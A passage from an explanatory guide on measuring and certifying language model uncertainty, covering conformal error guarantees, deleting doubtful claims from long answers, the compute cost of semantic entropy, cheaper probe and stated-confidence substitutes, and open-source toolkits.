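Here n is the number of answers given and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 180 answers and δ at 10%, the margin is 9.1 percentage points. The procedure starts with the strictest cut-off and stops at the first failure. For a target of 20%, a cut-off of 0 passes (10% + 9.1% = 19.1%) and 0.50 fails (12.8% + 7.7% = 20.5%), so the system would answer 180 of the 400 questions, compared with 310 without the margin. Kotte tried this version on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of up to 20%, and could certify only 51.

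All these guarantees assume that new questions are statistically interchangeable with those in the calibration set. Kotte applied cut-offs from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the error rate was already above the target, and 14 of them missed the target. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) points out that changing the model's settings after calibration can also void the guarantee, even if the questions stay the same. A new temperature or model version therefore calls for a new calibration.

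### Removing doubtful claims from long answers

A long answer may be worth keeping even if one claim in it is doubtful. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a form of calibration that deletes such claims:

1. Split each calibration answer into claims, score each claim and label it true or false.
2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims above it.
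3. Sort these thresholds and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 answers and a tolerance of 10%, this is the 90th.
4. In new answers, delete every claim that scores no higher than this threshold, and join the rest into a text.

On average, at least 90% of the shortened answers will then contain no false claims. In the Renwick biography, the share of other biographies that supported each claim was 1.00 for botanist, 0.40 for Aberdeen and 0.30 for the birth year. A threshold of 0.35 would remove only the year, while 0.45 would also remove Aberdeen, leaving "Ada Renwick was a botanist."

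An empty answer also counts as having no false claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on models given reference texts and found that strict targets often left answers empty or uninformative. A tester should therefore report how many answers still contain useful information. The guarantee also failed when the questions differed from the calibration set or the tests included distracting material. Small entailment models scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

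Deleting a claim is riskier in a chain of reasoning, where later steps may depend on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to such chains.

### What ten extra responses cost

Measuring agreement with ten extra responses takes 11 generations per question. If all ten responses agree, clustering takes nine comparisons, or 18 one-way entailment checks. If all ten differ, it takes 45 comparisons, or 90 checks. A service that handles 10,000 questions a day would need 100,000 extra responses and between 180,000 and 900,000 checks.

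Karimi and colleagues timed their method on Llama 3 8B with a single consumer graphics card. One answer took 0.86 seconds. The full measurement took 5.47 seconds, or 6.4 times as long. Sampling took 4.21 seconds of that. They used embeddings to group the responses, so the time does not include any entailment checks. Memory use rose from 9.3 to 12.3 gigabytes.

Whether the delay matters depends on the task. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, consider five to ten seconds per reply too slow for high-volume clinical work. They describe sending routine requests to a small, fast model instead. A pharmacist checking one unusual drug interaction might be willing to wait longer.

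### Cheaper substitutes

| Method | Responses per question | Access needed | Labels needed for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 11 | Text | No |
| Semantic entropy probe | 1 | Internal states | No |
| Correctness probe | 1 | Internal states | Yes |
| Stated confidence | 1 | Text | Only to retrain the model |
| Sampling after a doubtful first check | 1 to 11 | Depends on the first check | Depends on the first check |

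All five still need labelled answers to set a cut-off.

A semantic entropy probe predicts whether semantic entropy is high or low without sampling several responses. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) generated one answer to each training question and saved the model's internal state. They then sampled ten more responses, calculated their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They trained a simple classifier to predict that label from the saved state. Training requires sampling, but each new question takes only one pass through the model. The probe can also use the internal state from before the model generates its first word, so a system could decline a question without producing an answer.

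The probes predicted high entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. They were less accurate than sampling at finding wrong answers. On unfamiliar question sets, however, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher than that of probes trained on correctness, depending on the model.

Kossen and colleagues also checked whether a probe responds to real changes in uncertainty. When they gave Llama 2 7B passages containing the answers, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on such passages. They suspect, however, that some of the probe's success on biomedical questions came from recognising yes-or-no questions, which have few possible answers.

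Because a probe learns from semantic entropy, it is likely to miss errors that the model repeats. Phillips and colleagues generally got better results by combining it with a correctness probe. Both probes read the same internal state, so the combination still takes one pass, but the correctness probe needs labelled answers.

Asking the model for its confidence takes only a few extra tokens and works without access to internal states. The reliability of the stated confidence depends heavily on training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions, some with missing evidence. One version received a reward only for correct answers. The other received the same reward minus (confidence − correctness)², where correctness is 1 or 0. A wrong answer with 90% confidence would reduce the reward by 0.81, while one with 20% confidence would reduce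 it by only 0.04.

| Training | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

When the model was trained on correctness alone, its stated confidence was useless for finding errors. The additional penalty made it informative and hardly changed accuracy, but on new tasks the stated confidence still differed from the actual success rate by 21 points on average. Users of a commercial model usually can't retrain it this way, so they need to test its stated confidence on their own questions.

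A system can also reserve sampling for questions that look doubtful after a check that takes little compute, such as a probe or first-token confidence. If the check sends 30% of questions on to sampling, the average falls from 11 responses per question to four. But confident errors pass the check and never reach sampling.

Another option is to draw three responses and continue only if they disagree. In the sotorasib example, if the true shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, three responses will all agree about one time in four, and ten less than 1% of the time, so stopping early would often miss the disagreement. Whichever check comes first, the tester should calibrate the whole procedure, since a cut-off chosen for ten responses may not suit a mixture of short and full measurements.

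### Software toolkits

A tester doesn't have to program these scores from scratch. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) names two toolkits, LM-Polygraph and UQLM, that implement the main types, including the share of responses that agree, discrete semantic entropy, the number of clusters, the degree measure of Lin and colleagues, and length-normalised probability.

The toolkits are open source, so a tester can inspect how they calculate each score. The tester still has to decide how much detail must match, which sampling settings suit the task, what counts as a correct answer and how serious each kind of mistake is. Default settings are a starting point, and results from two toolkits are comparable only if their settings match.

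The sotorasib responses are a convenient test of a new installation. Discrete semantic entropy should be 0.90 or 0.61 nats, depending on how the program groups the vague answer. Any other value means the program has clustered the other responses differently or uses another formula or unit, such as bits.
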